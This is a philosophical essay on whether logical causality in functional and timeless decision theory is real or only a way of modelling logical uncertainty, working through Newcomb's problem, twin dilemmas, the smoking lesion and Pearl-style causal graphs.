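# Whether logical causality is real or a way of modelling uncertainty

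## The question and the ideas it rests on

Logical causality is a relation that some decision theorists believe runs from the output of a computation to everything that depends on that output. Two people who reason by exactly the same steps from exactly the same beliefs will reach the same conclusion, even if they never meet. Under several theories of rational choice, a person can use this agreement when she decides, because reaching her own conclusion settles what the other person concludes. The dispute is over whether "settles" names a relation in the world, like the one between a spark and the fire it lights, or only describes a convenient way for a reasoner to represent what she does not yet know.

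### Three decision problems

The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma between duplicates. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent and her perfect psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. (The dollars stand for utility, meaning how much the agent values the outcome.) Each knows that the other reasons as she does, from the same considerations.

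The whole case for defecting is that it pays $1,000 more than cooperating, whatever the twin does. This argument is hard to fault, but twins who accept it get $1,000 each, while twins who reject it get $1 million each. Nothing the agent does sends a signal to the other room. Yet if the two are perfect twins, she will never collect the $1,001,000, because that requires them to choose differently. The question is whether she may count her twin's choice among the things her own choice settles.

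The two established theories of rational choice disagree about what she should do. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose physical effects she expects to be best. Her act has no effects in the other room, so she should defect. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act she would be most glad to learn she had done. Learning that she had cooperated would be excellent news about her twin, so she should cooperate. Causal theorists object that this confuses a sign of a good outcome with a means to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the twin's cooperation as "auspicious but not efficacious".

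Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has the same structure, with a predictor in place of the twin. An agent faces a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor did this before the agent arrived and is now gone.

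An agent who follows EDT takes one box. Given that she takes only box B, the chance that it is full is 99%, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both, the chance is 1%, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for EDT's one-boxing figure, but give $990,000 for the same sum later.) An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes. If *p* is the chance that box B is already full, her act cannot change *p*, so one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that each prisoner in the twin dilemma faces a Newcomb problem, in which the other prisoner's act corresponds to whether box B is full.

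The smoking lesion problem, due to Brian Skyrms, makes it difficult to side with EDT. Without this problem, one could follow EDT, take the money in the cases above, and never mention any strange kind of dependence. In the problem's imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal lung cancer. The cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of everyone else. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. She can't see or control whether she has the lesion.

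Under CDT she smokes, since smoking does her no harm. Under EDT she refrains, because learning that she smokes would be bad news. Even a very small correlation is enough for this result. If *d* is the difference between a smoker's chance of having the lesion and an abstainer's, refraining counts as good news worth 0.98 × $1,000,000 × *d*, against the $1,000 of pleasure she gives up, so she refrains whenever *d* exceeds about a tenth of a percentage point. This looks like a plain mistake, because refraining does not remove a lesion.

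According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain from smoking. Most causal theorists accept the first option. They answer the objection that two-boxers miss out on the million by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Some add, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that it may be wise to cultivate a disposition to one-box ahead of time, even though one-boxing itself remains irrational.

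Yudkowsky and Soares want to one-box *and* smoke, so they need a difference between a predictor and a lesion. They argue that a CDT agent would sign a binding contract to take one box if it took effect before the prediction, but would turn down a binding contract never to smoke. They conclude that the two problems differ in some way that matters to decisions. This is right, but a causal theorist can explain it without any new relation, because a contract that takes effect before the prediction is an ordinary physical cause of the prediction. The argument does not show that any difference remains once the predictor has left, which is the point in dispute.

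What remains, on Yudkowsky and Soares's view, is that the predictor has a working model of the agent. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, whether or not they share a design or a manufacturer. Yudkowsky and Soares call this *subjunctive dependence*: when two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both depends on that function. They distinguish it from coincidence, as when a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. Under their theory, functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose the output of her decision function that is best given that everything computing the function will produce the same output. The predictor's model approximately computes that function, but the lesion does not.

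### Causal graphs and logical uncertainty

Judging whether this dependence resembles causation requires a fairly exact account of ordinary causation. Yudkowsky took his from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes with graphs.

A causal graph consists of variables and the arrows between them. Each variable gets its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and its own independent noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level is the product of whether the gas is on and where the knob points. The flame is the gas level times whether someone has pressed the igniter. How well the meat cooks is the flame times whether there is meat on the grill. With the gas on, the igniter pressed, the meat in place and the knob at 3, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

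The Markov condition connects such a graph with probabilities by requiring that each variable, given its parents, be independent of everything that does not descend from it. Once a cook knows how high the flame is and whether there is meat over it, knowing the position of the knob does not help him predict how the meat will turn out; the flame "screens off" the knob. Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that the condition holds whenever the noise terms are independent of each other. The condition implies that if two variables still correlate after accounting for all their known parents, and neither descends from the other, the graph is missing an arrow or a common cause.

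Pearl's other essential idea is the difference between seeing and doing. If the cook sees a low flame on a working grill, he may infer that somebody has turned the knob down. If he instead pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low flame with a match, the meat will come out rare, but he learns nothing about the knob, which still points to 3. Seeing is conditioning, which carries information both up and down the arrows. Lighting the kerosene is an intervention, which Pearl writes as *do*. It sets a variable directly, removes the arrows into it and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

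We can now state the dispute over Newcomb's problem in two short formulas. In the graph, the agent's predisposition is a parent of both her act and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in box B. *V* stands for the value of what she receives, and E for its expected value.

- EDT: choose the act *a* that maximizes E(*V* | act = *a*). Learning the act tells her about her predisposition, and through it about the box.
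- CDT: choose the act *a* that maximizes E(*V* | do(act = *a*)). The intervention cuts the arrow from predisposition to act, so the box stays as it was.

Some defenders of EDT think that even conditioning should lead her to take both boxes. Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent knows her own beliefs and desires, and that these are the common cause of her choice and the prediction. Knowing them screens off her choice from the prediction, so taking one box gives her no further evidence about what was predicted. This is called the "tickle defense" because the agent notices in herself the inclination that carries the evidence. The same argument recommends smoking in the lesion case. Paul Horwich objected that an agent might know what she believes and wants without knowing the mechanism that turns those beliefs and desires into a choice.

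Horwich's objection is close to the last idea needed here, logical uncertainty, which means not knowing a mathematical fact that is already settled by what one does know. Someone who has read "6288 + 1048" but not yet added it up is in this position. She has all the information she needs and only has to do the calculation. Ordinary probability theory can't represent her uncertainty because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Anyone who followed it exactly would see at once everything that follows from what she knows. An agent in the middle of a decision is much like the person who hasn't done the sum. She may know her beliefs, her goals and her method of weighing them, but not yet know which choice they lead to.

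Timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's 2009–2010 forerunner of FDT, starts from this gap. In his *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), the agent adds the unknown output of her computation to the causal graph as a variable and chooses as though she were setting its value.

### The exchange of 2009

The question came up in the comments on *Ingredients*, which appeared on the discussion forum Less Wrong. Yudkowsky wrote there that a person can exert "logical control" over the value of a fixed mathematical function, provided that the function has a copy of her embedded in it. Gary Drescher objected that "control" sounded too much like causation. Drescher had written *Good and Real* (2006), a book about paradoxes from physics to ethics, and Yudkowsky and Soares later listed him among the people with ideas close to FDT. Drescher preferred to say that we have a *choice about* the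 output. He thought that causes are real, but that people tend to confuse them with the wider class of things they have a choice about. He accepted the word "control" in the usual special case where the link between means and end is causal.

Yudkowsky asked what made the case special. He argued that if an agent who is uncertain about the output of her own decision computation divides up the universe in Pearl's way, her decision appears in the graph as the "logical cause" of the million dollars in box B. If Drescher meant "physical" by "causal", Yudkowsky asked, "what is physics except math?" Or Drescher might have meant that the local causal relations in physics are the basic ones, and that logical causality is only a convenient way to organize one's uncertainty, plus a recipe for counterfactuals that happens to win. Yudkowsky added in parentheses that this last view "may have some justice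 to it".

Drescher answered that he did not know about "ontologically basic", but that physical laws and initial conditions together have the important property of compactly specifying all of space-time. This point is more about economy of description than about what is ultimately real.

Neither man pursued the point in that exchange. Yudkowsky's remark was a parenthesis in a comment thread, not a considered position. Yet he had the most invested in logical causality, and he thought the deflating answer might be partly right. Drescher was working on a theory that gave causes a smaller role from the start. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a post that grew out of a reply to another of his comments, describes an agent who uses whatever inference system she has to pick the action that *implies* the facts she most prefers.

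### Three readings

Yudkowsky's questions run together several answers that are worth separating.

On the realist reading, the dependence holds whatever anyone knows or models. Even if the twins were at opposite ends of the universe with nobody watching, what each of them does would depend on what their shared way of reasoning concludes. Parts of *Functional Decision Theory* suggest this reading. Yudkowsky and Soares claim there that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's display depends on it both causally and subjunctively. If physical causation is real and is one kind of subjunctive dependence, then subjunctive dependence ought to be real too.

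On the deflationary reading, the dependence is a feature of how a reasoner organizes her uncertainty and her hypotheticals. Other parts of the same paper suggest this reading. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares decline to take a view on the metaphysical status of computations and say that they speak of a logical object only to simplify the exposition. They compare the hypothetical scenarios in an agent's head to notes on scratch paper. *Ingredients* goes further and treats counterfactuals as constructs that we may build in whatever way produces a winning decision theory. What the inventors of these theories wrote supports both readings without committing them to either, so we can't settle the matter by appealing to their beliefs.

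The deflationary reading also combines a claim about uncertainty with a claim about hypotheticals. The first is that the logical variable stands for something the agent has not worked out. The second is that she finds it useful to ask what would follow if the computation came out one way or the other. The second claim can hold without the first, because a person might keep asking the hypothetical question long after she had worked out the answer.

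The parity reading is that logical and physical causation have the same standing, whatever that standing is. Because it is a comparison, it does not compete with the other two readings in the way they compete with each other, and one can arrive at it from opposite directions. "What is physics except math?" suggests that logical causes are as real as physical ones. *Stuff That Makes Stuff Happen*, an essay on causality, supports parity from the other direction by claiming that any causal model is "a way of factorizing our uncertainty about the universe". If that is true of the gas grill, its being true of the twins does not count against logical causality. Parity most plainly excludes the view that Yudkowsky granted some justice to, which is deflationary about logic and realist about physics.

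### Four questions to put to them

*Does the dependence remain when no uncertainty is left?* An engineer who knows everything about the grill can still truly say that a lower flame would have left the meat rare. Someone who has traced every step of the twins' reasoning, and knows that both cooperate, has no uncertainty left to model. If the logical variable was only a placeholder for ignorance, then for her the variable and the arrows out of it are gone. If she can still truly say that the twin would have defected had the computation come out "defect", the dependence involves more than ignorance. The difficulty is that her "if" describes something impossible, just as "if 6288 + 1048 were 7337" does.

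Another question is whether logical causality has a direction. Physical causes run in one direction, as when a flame cooks meat but the meat does not light the flame. The agreement between two calculators is symmetric, yet FDT draws arrows from the function to the displays and never back, and it needs a reason for doing so. Correlations alone often cannot settle the direction even for physical causes. Suppose *X* and *Z* correlate, but become independent once one knows *Y*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this pattern may fit a chain from *X* through *Y* to *Z*, the same chain backwards, or a common cause *Y* with two effects. Scientists can tell these apart by finding out which event came first, or by interfering with one variable and watching the others. Neither method works for sums, because they do not happen at particular times and nobody can interfere with them.

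Subjunctive dependence holds between systems that compute the same function, so it requires a fact about which systems do. Perfect twins look like an easy case, but Newcomb's predictor is harder. She is not a copy of the agent, she may work from a few pages of notes, and she is wrong one time in a hundred. If it is up to an onlooker whether her notes count as running the agent's decision function, then it is also up to the onlooker whether the million depends on the agent's choice, which would count against realism about logical causality.

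A defect shared by every kind of causation doesn't count specially against logical causation, and physical causation has problems of its own. Pearl treats the Markov condition as a theorem about systems that meet certain assumptions, while Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines treat it as something closer to an empirical posit, and it typically fails for measurements on entangled particles. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* opens with another philosopher's complaint that relatively little work has gone into clarifying what endorsing a causal model commits someone to. But physical causation is plainly ahead on one point, because Pearl explained how to work out the arrows in a causal model from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study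 of their theory.

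## How an unknown mathematical result becomes a node in a causal graph

Yudkowsky did explain where the arrows come from in the simplest case. He wrote *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* in reply to Wei Dai, another contributor to Less Wrong, who had asked why Yudkowsky hadn't mentioned earlier that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty. He begins with an argument about two calculators, which involves no decisions. He concludes from it that anyone who represents her beliefs as a causal graph and is unsure how a calculation will come out needs a separate variable for the result.

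### Two calculators and one product

Suppose a calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both set to compute 123 × 456. An astronomer on Earth knows exactly how each machine works and its initial physical state, but she hasn't done the multiplication. If she hears that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, she will conclude that the Venus calculator does too, possibly before light could have travelled from one planet to the other.

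An instant inference like this can have an ordinary causal explanation. If a friend seals two copies of a letter in envelopes and sends one to each planet, whoever opens the Mars envelope knows at once what the Venus envelope contains. In a causal graph, the text of the letter is a common parent of both copies. With the calculators, however, the astronomer already knows every physical ancestor of the two displays. By the Markov condition, her remaining doubt about one display should then be unrelated to her doubt about the other. Since the two are clearly related, her graph must lack an arrow or a common cause.

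An arrow from the Mars display to the Venus display would be wrong, because if a vandal forced the Mars display to read 11,111, the astronomer would have no reason to expect anything different on Venus. Adding another physical cause doesn't solve the problem either. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) considers two calculators that both multiply 758439 by 990452, where the question is whether the third digit of the result is odd or even. A possible common cause is that both machines are calculators loaded with the same input. But someone who knows the states of the machines has already taken that into account, so on this graph the outputs are independent for her, even though she still doesn't know the product. She also can't merge the two outputs into a single variable, because one machine may multiply correctly while the other has a faulty carry mechanism.

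The remaining step is to add a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each display. Yudkowsky calls this the "Platonic" node. No physical variable has an arrow into it. If someone tosses a coin to decide which calculation to type into both machines, the coin affects what the displays show but not what 123 × 456 equals.

TDT treats a decision the same way. Upbringing and education help determine which person is deciding, and so which computation runs, while the decision is the output of that computation.

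### The numbers

The new node's behavior is easier to see when calculators make mistakes, because the displays of perfect calculators all match the node and make it look like a formality. *Ingredients* briefly considers three calculators whose transistors are slightly random. Two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086.

Suppose the answer to a long sum is either 17 or 18, and the astronomer thinks the two are equally likely. Each calculator shows the right answer 90% of the time and the other number 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. Before she sees any display, she thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the Venus calculator shows 17.

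Then she learns that Mars shows 17. The answer is now 17 with probability 0.9. Venus can show 17 in two ways, by being right about 17 or by being wrong about 18, so the probability that it does is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Each display of 17 multiplies the odds in favor of 17 by nine, because a calculator is nine times as likely to show 17 when that is the answer as when it isn't. Each display of 18 divides the odds by nine. If two of three calculators show 17 and the third shows 18, the odds are 9 × 9 ÷ 9, or nine to one, so the probability that the answer is 17 is 0.9.

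The astronomer reasons from the displays to the answer, and from the answer to any display she hasn't seen. She would reason the same way about several unreliable thermometers in one room. Yudkowsky concluded that uncertainty about the result of a computation "really does behave like a standard causal node".

Now suppose she works out the sum and gets 17. From then on she assigns a probability of 0.9 to Venus showing 17, whatever Mars shows. One display no longer helps her predict the other.

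### Where the correlation comes from

Someone might take this last step as a point for the deflationary reading, since the correlation has gone along with the ignorance.

But thermometers behave in the same way. Two thermometers in a room usually agree, so someone who has seen only the first can make a good guess about the second. Once she knows the temperature, the first reading is no further help, even though the temperature causes both readings. A common cause is supposed to screen off its effects from each other, so the fact that the answer screens off the displays from each other doesn't show that it isn't their common cause.

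A better argument for the deflationary reading starts from the fact that a room's temperature varies, while the answer to a sum does not. A year's log would show the two thermometers rising and falling together, whether or not anyone had been unsure of the temperature. Suppose a similar log records the calculators repeating one sum a thousand times, and the answer is 17. Each shows 17 about 900 times. The Venus calculator shows 17 just as often when the Mars calculator is wrong as when it is right, so the log contains no correlation, because the answer is always the same. A correlation would appear only if the log covered different sums, some of which come to 17 and some to 18.

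| Sums in the log | How often Venus shows 17 | When Mars shows 17 | When Mars shows 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half come to 17, half to 18 | 50% | 82% | 18% |
| Nine in ten come to 17, the rest to 18 | 82% | 89% | 50% |
| One sum, repeated, which comes to 17 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The two displays match in 82% of runs in all three logs, so one can't tell from the match rate whether they correlate. How much someone can learn about the Venus display by looking at the Mars display differs between the logs and depends entirely on which sums went into each one.

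So the astronomer's jump from 0.5 to 0.82 corresponds to a record of sums that seem to her like the one she is asking about, not to anything in the record of that sum itself.

This also affects the argument from the Markov condition. In the original case, where the calculators make no mistakes, the condition fails for the astronomer's probabilities, not for the machines' behavior. A colleague who knows everything she knows, and who also does the multiplication, assigns probability 1 to each calculator displaying 56,088. Two certain events are always independent, so his graph satisfies the condition without an extra node. In *Ingredients*, Yudkowsky claims only that a probability distribution which includes logical uncertainty "appears to need cause-like nodes". In a later discussion, he said that the trouble with logical uncertainty is that it goes away if you analyze it enough.

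A realist can answer that physical uncertainty goes away too. If the weather is deterministic, someone with a complete description of the atmosphere and unlimited time to calculate could predict both thermometer readings with certainty. That's fair, but the atmosphere will be in a different state tomorrow, while 123 × 456 will still be 56,088. The realist therefore needs a set of calculations across which the answer varies, and the astronomer can't be free to choose which ones belong in it.

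### Which sums belong together

The obvious candidate is the set of sums that she can't tell apart from this one without working them out. It gives the right numbers, but it makes the correlation depend on her skill. Suppose a colleague notices that her list contains an odd number of odd numbers. The total must then be odd, so it is 17, and he can ignore Mars when predicting Venus's result. Only she needs the node, even though the calculators are the same for both of them.

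One could instead pick the set by a feature of the sum itself, such as having six terms. But every sum has many features, and nothing about the sum makes one of them the relevant one. The same sum may also be the fourth exercise in a textbook, or the only sum in the chapter that includes a 7. The share of sums that come to 17 will differ between the sets these features pick out, and the strength of the correlation will differ with it, as in the table.

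Perhaps a set isn't needed. In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008), Janzing and Schölkopf developed a way to draw causal graphs from single observations. If two novels share forty pages word for word, we can conclude that one author copied the other or that both copied a third, without collecting more pairs of novels. Janzing and Schölkopf make this reasoning exact with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given object. Two objects share information if one program can print both and be shorter than two separate programs combined. In their version of the Markov condition, once an object's parents are given, it shares no information with anything that doesn't descend from it.

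This gives the wrong answer for error-free calculators, even though it seems to suit a realist because the length of the shortest program doesn't depend on what anybody believes. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count how long a program runs. Given the full starting state of the Mars calculator, a very short program can print its display by simulating the machine until it stops. The same is true for Venus. Once the starting states are given, the two displays have almost no information left to share, so the condition holds without a logical node.

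One could get the node back by counting only programs that finish quickly. Janzing and Schölkopf discuss replacing Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general, with criteria that people can check. But then somebody has to choose the time limit, and 123 × 456 would get a node under a tight limit but not under a generous one. What a program can do in a thousand steps is objective, so this isn't quite the deflationary reading. Still, it is hard to see what would make a thousand the right number, other than the abilities of whoever is doing the reasoning.

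*Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, addresses the same problem for an agent that knows too much. It describes the intuition that some logical facts cause others as "pointing to something real", and aims to define this causation by conditional independence, as one might define ordinary causal graphs. But once an agent knows all the facts, their joint probabilities show nothing about how they are connected, so the agent needs some way to forget the facts.

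The author suggests that a reasoner might return to an earlier state of her own beliefs. Or she might use an early step of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them step by step, because the result would still be uncertain at that step. Either way, the graph is specific to a particular reasoner at a particular stage of her thinking.

The post's remaining proposal is more useful to a realist. It measures how much information the *arguments* for two facts have in common. Roughly, two facts are connected if a proof of one helps you write a proof of the other. On this test the calculators are connected even for someone who knows the answer, and nobody has to choose a set of sums. A step-by-step proof that the Mars machine shows 56,088 includes a long multiplication, and you can reuse most of the proof for the Venus machine. But the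 post only sketches the idea, and the author would want to check that the graphs it produces match our intuitions about what causes what.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't start from correlation, so they avoid the question of which sums belong together. Subjunctive dependence only requires two systems to compute the same function, which is possible even with a single sum that never varies. This is an improvement, but it makes the logical node part of the definition. The calculator argument was attractive because Yudkowsky tried to derive the node from a rule that people already accept for physical causes.

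### What the construction leaves out

Yudkowsky said from the start that the construction was unfinished. In *Ingredients* he lists kinds of computation he could not yet put into a graph properly: those that depend on other computations, those that correlate with others to an uncertain degree, and those that reason abstractly about others without simulating them exactly.

The last of these is a serious omission, because it may well describe the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Unless she runs an exact copy of the agent's reasoning, she is doing a different calculation about the agent's calculation, and the two usually come out the same. The example of two calculators doing the same sum doesn't explain how to draw an arrow from the agent's decision to that prediction, so whoever draws it has to rely on judgment.

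Yudkowsky's defense was that causal decision theory is worse off, because its supporters take the whole set of counterfactual probabilities as given, like "mana from heaven", while TDT at least explains in more detail where they come from. He also pointed out that in philosophers' puzzles the causal structure comes with the story. That's true, so a causal theorist who is given Newcomb's problem does no more work to find the arrows in her graph than Yudkowsky does. Pearl's methods for finding arrows give her an advantage only outside the puzzles.

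He also came to doubt whether the Platonic answer was the right node. While discussing a difficulty with TDT, he wrote that he was pretty sure his own brain drew the graph that way, but not sure that it was correct. He thought a more principled graph might represent uncertainty about *which* mathematical fact affects each calculator.

A calculator whose carry mechanism sticks illustrates his point. One can describe it as doing 123 × 456 badly or, equally well, as computing a slightly different function correctly. On the second description, its display depends on the state of its circuits and on the results of several functions, one for each possible state.

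The two graphs differ on what happens when the machines are wrong together. Suppose the astronomer knows that the product is 56,088, and then reads 56,086 on the Mars display. If the correct product is the only thing the displays have in common, she learns nothing about the Venus display. But suppose both machines are prone to the same fault, and she has never worked out what that fault does to this product. Then the Mars reading gives her a good idea of what Venus will show, because if Venus has the fault as well, it will also show 56,086. Knowing the right answer does not screen off one display from the other here, because both might also depend on the output of the faulty function. How many logical nodes she needs, and what they stand for, depends on which functions she takes the machines to be computing, which the example was meant to make obvious.

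Another limitation came out in 2012, when a Less Wrong reader explained why TDT had baffled him for years. He had expected a graph with arrows between computations, so that an intervention somewhere in the middle could cut one computation off from its parents. In Yudkowsky's graphs, computations cause other things, but nothing in the model causes them. The reader called this use of causal graphs "trivial", though he didn't mean it as a complaint.

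The calculator example cannot show whether the Platonic node causes the displays or is only very informative about them. Pearl's *do* differs from ordinary conditioning only because it removes the arrows into a variable, and the Platonic node has none. Setting the answer to 17 and learning that it is 17 therefore lead to exactly the same probabilities for the displays. A graph that began with a room's temperature would have the same problem, but one can extend that graph back to the thermostat, turn the dial and see what happens. Extending the calculator graph in the same way would require finding something that makes 123 × 456 equal 56,088.

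*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) described these gaps more exactly but did not fill them. It considers a graphical version of updateless decision theory, a relative of TDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy without updating on what she has observed. According to the paper, it was not yet clear how to encode logical relations in a graph, or how a change to one node should affect the rest. A highly accurate model of the world would also describe it in terms of molecules, so someone would have to find the algorithms in it. The paper adds that even a reliable way to identify every copy of the agent's algorithm might not be enough to produce a satisfactory graph.

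*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats FDT as causal decision theory with two changes. The agent picks the best rule for deciding instead of the best act, and she uses a logical notion of causality instead of a physical one. Her calculation is then easy to write down as the expected value of what she gets, given an intervention on the variable that stands for her decision rule. But to carry it out, she would have to know what the intervention changes, and the paper concludes that "something like a formal theory of logical causality would be needed" for this.

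## How changing that node guides a decision

Yudkowsky and Soares do not supply such a theory. They assume that the agent already has a correct graph, logical nodes included, and explain how she should use it. Their rule is

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the action *a* that maximizes E(*V* | do(*F* = *a*))

*P* is the agent's probability distribution over the variables in her model, *G* is the graph that connects them, and *x* is everything she has observed. *V* and E are again the value of what she receives and its expected value. *F* is the logical node, which stands for the output of this rule when it runs on *P*, *G* and *x*. For each available action, the agent sets *F* to that action, updates the variables downstream of *F* in the graph, and calculates the expected value of what she would receive. She then takes the action with the highest expected value.

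A rule can contain a node for its own output without being circular, because she can have a variable for the output without knowing its value, just as the astronomer had one for 123 × 456. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

The *do* operator is a bigger problem. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any mathematical statement and updates the agent's beliefs to a scenario where it is true. They didn't know how to define one, so they borrowed Pearl's *do*. Whenever the agent sets *F* to an action she won't choose, she supposes something impossible. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek lists the lack of a theory of such suppositions among FDT's main challenges.

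### The rule at work

In Newcomb's problem, *F* has an arrow to the agent's act and another to the prediction, which determines what is in box B. The box is 99% likely to be full if she sets *F* to "one box" and 1% likely if she sets it to "two boxes". Her expected payoff is therefore $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same as under EDT, so she takes one box. With these payoffs, she would do the same for any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time.

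A CDT agent with the same graph would set the act instead. This cuts the arrow from *F* to the act, so the prediction doesn't change, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever the chance that box B is full. Setting *F* cuts no arrows, because none lead into it.

The FDT agent does not switch to taking both boxes at the last moment, even though she knows she will take one box and is therefore 99% sure that box B is full. To imagine taking the other $1,000 as well, she has to imagine *F* outputting "two boxes", and in that scenario box B is probably empty.

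An FDT agent reasons this way even when she can see the money. In Drescher's version of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to take only that box when it is full. An FDT agent who sees a full box B sets the node for "what I do when I see a full box". Setting it to "two boxes" makes it likely that she would have seen an empty box, so she leaves the $1,000 behind. She still believes that the box in front of her is full, and imagines it empty only to evaluate the choice.

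The graph for the twin dilemma has arrows from *F* to both twins' acts. Setting *F* to "cooperate" gives the agent $1,000,000, and setting it to "defect" gives her $1,000. If she sets only her own act, she cuts the arrow from *F* to that act and leaves the arrow to her twin's act in place. Defecting is then worth $1,000 more than cooperating, however likely her twin is to cooperate.

In the smoking lesion problem, a CDT agent sets the act of smoking, which cuts the arrow from the lesion to smoking, so she smokes. If *F* replaces the act in the graph, the lesion has to affect something other than *F*. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) explains why in a similar case. A function with fixed inputs has a fixed output, so no lesion can change it.

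In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the lesion affects the agent's tastes. People with the lesion enjoy smoking and people without it slightly dislike smoking, so the two groups run the decision rule on different inputs. The graph therefore needs a logical node for each group, and the lesion determines which node controls the act. The agent can't tell which group she is in. Suppose she has the lesion but gives this only probability *p*. Setting her group's node to "smoke" adds $1,000 if she has the lesion and nothing if she doesn't, because the other node would then control her act. It doesn't change *p* or her chance of cancer. Smoking is therefore worth *p* × $1,000 more than refraining, so she smokes.

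Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers drop it. It requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires, and it is hard to say where the correlation comes from. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the same difficulty using a parasite that makes people fond of cats. If everyone follows the same theory and pets the cat, petting it isn't evidence of infection.

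They prefer a blackmail case because it separates FDT from EDT without requiring the agent to be ignorant of her own tastes. A homeowner has heard a rumor of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor writes that he sent the letter only because exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying means that she has no termites. An FDT agent refuses because changing *F* changes whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites, so paying only loses her $1,000. A CDT agent also refuses.

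### Which node is hers to set

Besides the act and the function, an agent could set a third node. In the Less Wrong post *Decision theory* (2009), Anna Salamon compared three agents who use Pearl's method and differ only in which node they set. The first sets her act, the second sets her "innards" (the physical circuitry between her senses and her actions), and the third sets the output of the algorithm she carries out, as in TDT.

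| What she sets | Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who scanned her brain | Twin dilemma, with no physical link between the twins |
|---|---|---|
| Her act | Takes two boxes | Defects |
| Her physical make-up | Takes one box | Defects |
| The output of her algorithm | Takes one box | Cooperates |

The agent in the middle row wins the million without any logical node. Her brain physically causes both her act and the scan result, so if her brain were the one-boxing kind, the box would be full. A causal theorist will object that she can't choose her brain, but that objection is about what an agent controls, not about strange kinds of dependence.

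An agent who treats her decision as setting her own physical make-up defects against her twin, because her brain has no effect on her twin's brain. This is true even if the same factory built them both, because setting her make-up cuts the arrow that leads into it from the factory. Newcomb's problem is the usual example given in favour of logical causality, but an ordinary common cause is enough there as long as the predictor has examined the agent. An agent needs the logical node to get the better result only in cases like the twins.

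### What subjunctive dependence is

Subjunctive dependence requires two systems to compute the same function, so a chance match, like the two calculators both being pink, doesn't count. Levinstein and Soares give the example of a predictor who looks only at eye color, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. She will usually be right about blue-eyed people, but her prediction doesn't depend on how any of them reasons, so a blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes.

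Levinstein and Soares say that copies of a function match "for logical rather than causal reasons", so the copies don't need a shared history. Any two calculators on Earth have some history in common, since the people who built them learned the same arithmetic. But if humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently and built calculators on opposite sides of the universe, the calculators would agree just as well.

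One commenter on Salamon's post doubted that this agreement needs a third thing to explain it. He argued that when we see two similar plants, we compare them with each other and don't suppose that both are instances of a Platonic plant. He thought we should relate the processes in two heads in the same direct way.

Supporters of FDT use the term more loosely than the definition allows. Levinstein and Soares imagine that Death finds people by looking them up in an appointment book. Writing the book doesn't require running a copy of the agent's reasoning, yet they hold that if she thinks the book is reliable, in her view its contents depend on her decision procedure. Reliability can't be the test, though, because the eye-color predictor may be reliable too. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that they need a more general account of when a prediction depends on an agent's algorithm.

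The looseness matters for the claim that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of the scribe who copies down a calculator's display. They count this as subjunctive dependence because she would have written something different if the display had been different.

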